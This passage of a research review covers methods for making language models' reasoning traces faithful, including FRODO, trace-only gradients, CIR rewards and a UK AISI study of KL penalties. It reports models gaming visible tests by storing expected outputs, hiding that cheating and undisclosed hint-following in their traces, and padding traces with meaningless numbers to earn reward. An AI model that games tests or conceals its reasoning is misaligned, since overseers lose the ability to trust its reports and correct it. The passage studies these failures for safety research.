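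Paul and colleagues tested the second model by replacing correct steps with altered ones written by GPT-4 and measuring the drop in accuracy. A larger drop means the steps have more influence. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy dropped by 32.2 points after ordinary SFT with traces and by 39.9 points with FRODO. The difference was smaller on QuaRel, another question set, where the drops were 29.2 and 31.2 points. Removing the altered examples from training reduced FRODO's drop on StrategyQA to 34.6 points.

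FRODO trains the model to accept a false step, which isn't always desirable. It rewards the model only for following an error, not for ignoring or repairing it. Training the model to notice the error and correct it in writing would also keep the answer dependent on the trace.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, apply a similar idea to outcome reinforcement, but without altering any traces or rewards. The model samples its responses and receives its advantages as in ordinary GRPO. What changes is the update that follows, in which they limit how the model can learn to get from the question to the answer. They tried four versions:

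- **Update mask.** While computing the update, the network can't use attention to look directly from the answer to the question.
- **Gradient mask.** The network can look from the answer to the question as usual, but the update doesn't strengthen that connection.
- **Trace-only gradient.** Only computation at the positions of the trace directly changes the network's parameters.
- **FACT.** The program disturbs the network's internal representation of the question in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

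Ordinary GRPO reinforces the answer tokens equally whether or not the trace helped produce them. The trace-only gradient largely removes this effect, since a correct answer can change the parameters only through how the network writes and processes the trace.

However, blocking direct attention doesn't guarantee that the written words carry the information. The network processes the trace with the question in context, so its internal state at the trace positions can hold facts about the question that aren't in the text. The answer can still draw on these facts with the update mask in place, so tests that edit the text itself are important.

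In the first experiment, a model with a billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed the guess and seldom mentioned it. All four versions raised the rate of mentions, and the trace-only gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong. Jia and colleagues then changed the guess either in the question or in the trace and compared how far each edit moved the answer:

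$$\frac{|K_{\text{trace}}| - |K_{\text{question}}|}{|K_{\text{trace}}| + |K_{\text{question}}|}$$

K is the shift in the answer probabilities. If an edit to the trace moves them by 0.6 and the same edit to the question moves them by 0.2, the score is 0.5. Ordinary GRPO pushed the score increasingly below zero, meaning the question had more influence than the trace. The trace-only gradient and the two masks kept it near or above zero, and FACT helped less consistently. This is good evidence that the written text had gained influence, since nothing in the training rewarded this score.

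The second experiment had models repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to pass nearly all of these tests, often by storing the expected outputs in a table, but passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. No training method stopped this cheating. After ordinary GRPO, the traces almost never revealed it, while after training with the trace-only gradient, they usually did. The update mask and FACT also made the cheating easier to find in the traces, but the gradient mask did not, although it had worked on arithmetic. The methods ranked similarly for models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

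In the third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. The trace-only gradient did not lower accuracy on problems without hints. It also did not reduce how often the model followed a wrong hint, but when the model did follow one, the trace showed the hint at least implicitly in about 90% of cases. With ordinary GRPO, this share fell during training.

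The 90% may overstate how openly the model disclosed the hint. In the arithmetic experiment, a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hint's value. If the same rule applied here, then whenever the model followed the hint, any trace that stated its answer would have counted, because that answer is the hint's value. The rate of explicit acknowledgement is better evidence of openness, and it stayed stable with the trace-only gradient but fell with ordinary GRPO.

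Neither mask works with the usual fast implementation of attention, and both use memory that grows with the square of the text's length, which made them infeasible in the third experiment. The trace-only gradient avoids these problems.

### Text that only looks useful

If training rewards a measure of faithfulness, a higher score on that measure may show only that the model has learned to satisfy it. Gains on other tests are more convincing. The methods differ in how much evidence of this kind they have:

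| Method | Gain on the trained measure or a close relative | Gain on a different measure |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on traces, then GRPO (Yu) | – (GRPO rewarded only right answers) | CIR and SR |
| CIR reward (Yu) | CIR | SR |
| SR reward (Yu) | SR and SR− | CIR |
| Sentence rewards (Nie) | – | support for the answers, according to another judge |
| FRODO (Paul) | drop in accuracy after altered steps | how well the steps help another model predict the answer |
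| Trace-only gradient (Jia) | share of the answer's sensitivity that falls on the trace | edits to the hint, mentions of the hint |

For the trace-only gradient, the first column refers to gradient measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the question and the trace. Training didn't reward these measures directly, but it restricted the same gradients, so some improvement is unsurprising. Jia and colleagues chose them because they ranked two models in the same order as how often each acknowledged a hint. Another measure, based on hiding the trace from the answer, ranked the models in the opposite order, and Jia and colleagues judged it unreliable. That judgment may not be justified, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a trace can acknowledge a hint without affecting the answer.

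A trace can have a high CIR without containing any useful reasoning. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer almost no probability until the last tenth of the trace, then states it and repeats it. CIR is about 0.9, so with β = 1 the response earns about 0.9 even if the answer is wrong. A right answer that the model could have given from the start has a CIR of zero, so it earns 1. When right answers are rare, most of the reward a model can get comes from keeping its answer unpredictable until late in the trace.

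One printed example looks very much like this. The task is to find the fewest swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. After training with the CIR reward, the model sets up two lists, fills them with dozens of three-digit numbers with no visible connection to the string, and gives the answer 557, which is in neither list. The answer may well depend on the trace, since nobody could have predicted 557 from the question, but the trace is useless to a reader.

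The SR reward doesn't require correct steps either. On another problem of the same kind, the model trained with it counts ten swaps for each of two patterns and then concludes that the answer is −1 because the two numbers are equal.

Other examples are better. On matrix problems, models trained with either reward wrote out the matrix after each operation, while the model trained on answers alone only listed the operations. Yu and colleagues also used a language model to check the traces for concrete steps and explicit calculations, and found that both became more common. This check looked for calculations without testing whether they were right, so it could have approved the lists of arbitrary numbers. The obvious safeguard is to reward dependence and also check validity, at least on tasks where a program can do the checking.

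### A penalty that acts as a hidden reward

Developers may be training the trace even when they intend to reward only the answer. The penalty that GRPO often includes for drifting away from a reference copy of the model is equivalent to a charge for each token:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r - \beta\sum_i \log\frac{p_\theta(s_i \mid q, s_{<i})}{p_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid q, s_{<i})}\right]$$

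Here $s_{<i}$ is the text before token $s_i$, and β now sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.02 and the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.005. The penalty for that token is 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09. If the reward for a right answer is 1, the penalty for ten such tokens cancels almost all of it.

When the model needs the steps to reach the answer, the reward for a right answer can outweigh the penalty for diverging from the reference model. If it doesn't need them, the penalty favours a trace that resembles the reference model's, so the model may learn a new way to earn reward while its trace still describes the old one.

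The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found this pattern in a preliminary investigation published in June 2026. It trained models on tasks where they could earn reward by breaking their instructions. With the penalty, the traces were consistently less likely to match what the models did. One model's traces often failed to match even without the penalty, so the penalty wasn't the only cause. The chess runs had no such penalty either, and the model trained on best moves still wrote traces that didn't fit its answers.

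Applying the penalty only to the final output roughly halved the mismatch. But the penalty on the trace also helps keep it readable. On-policy distillation scores every token of the trace against a teacher, so UK AISI expects it could create a similar pressure. UK AISI recommends that companies which claim not to train on the trace also report indirect rewards of this kind.

The researchers also tried penalising traces that didn't match the output, and the mismatch almost disappeared. But the same language model judged the traces both during training and in the later measurement, so it is unclear whether the traces became more honest or only came to suit the judge. Making the traces match may also have a drawback, because models that wrote openly about the forbidden behaviour showed about three times as much misbehaviour on other tests as models that concealed it. UK AISI suggests that a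 model which reasons explicitly about bad behaviour may absorb it more deeply and carry it over to new situations.
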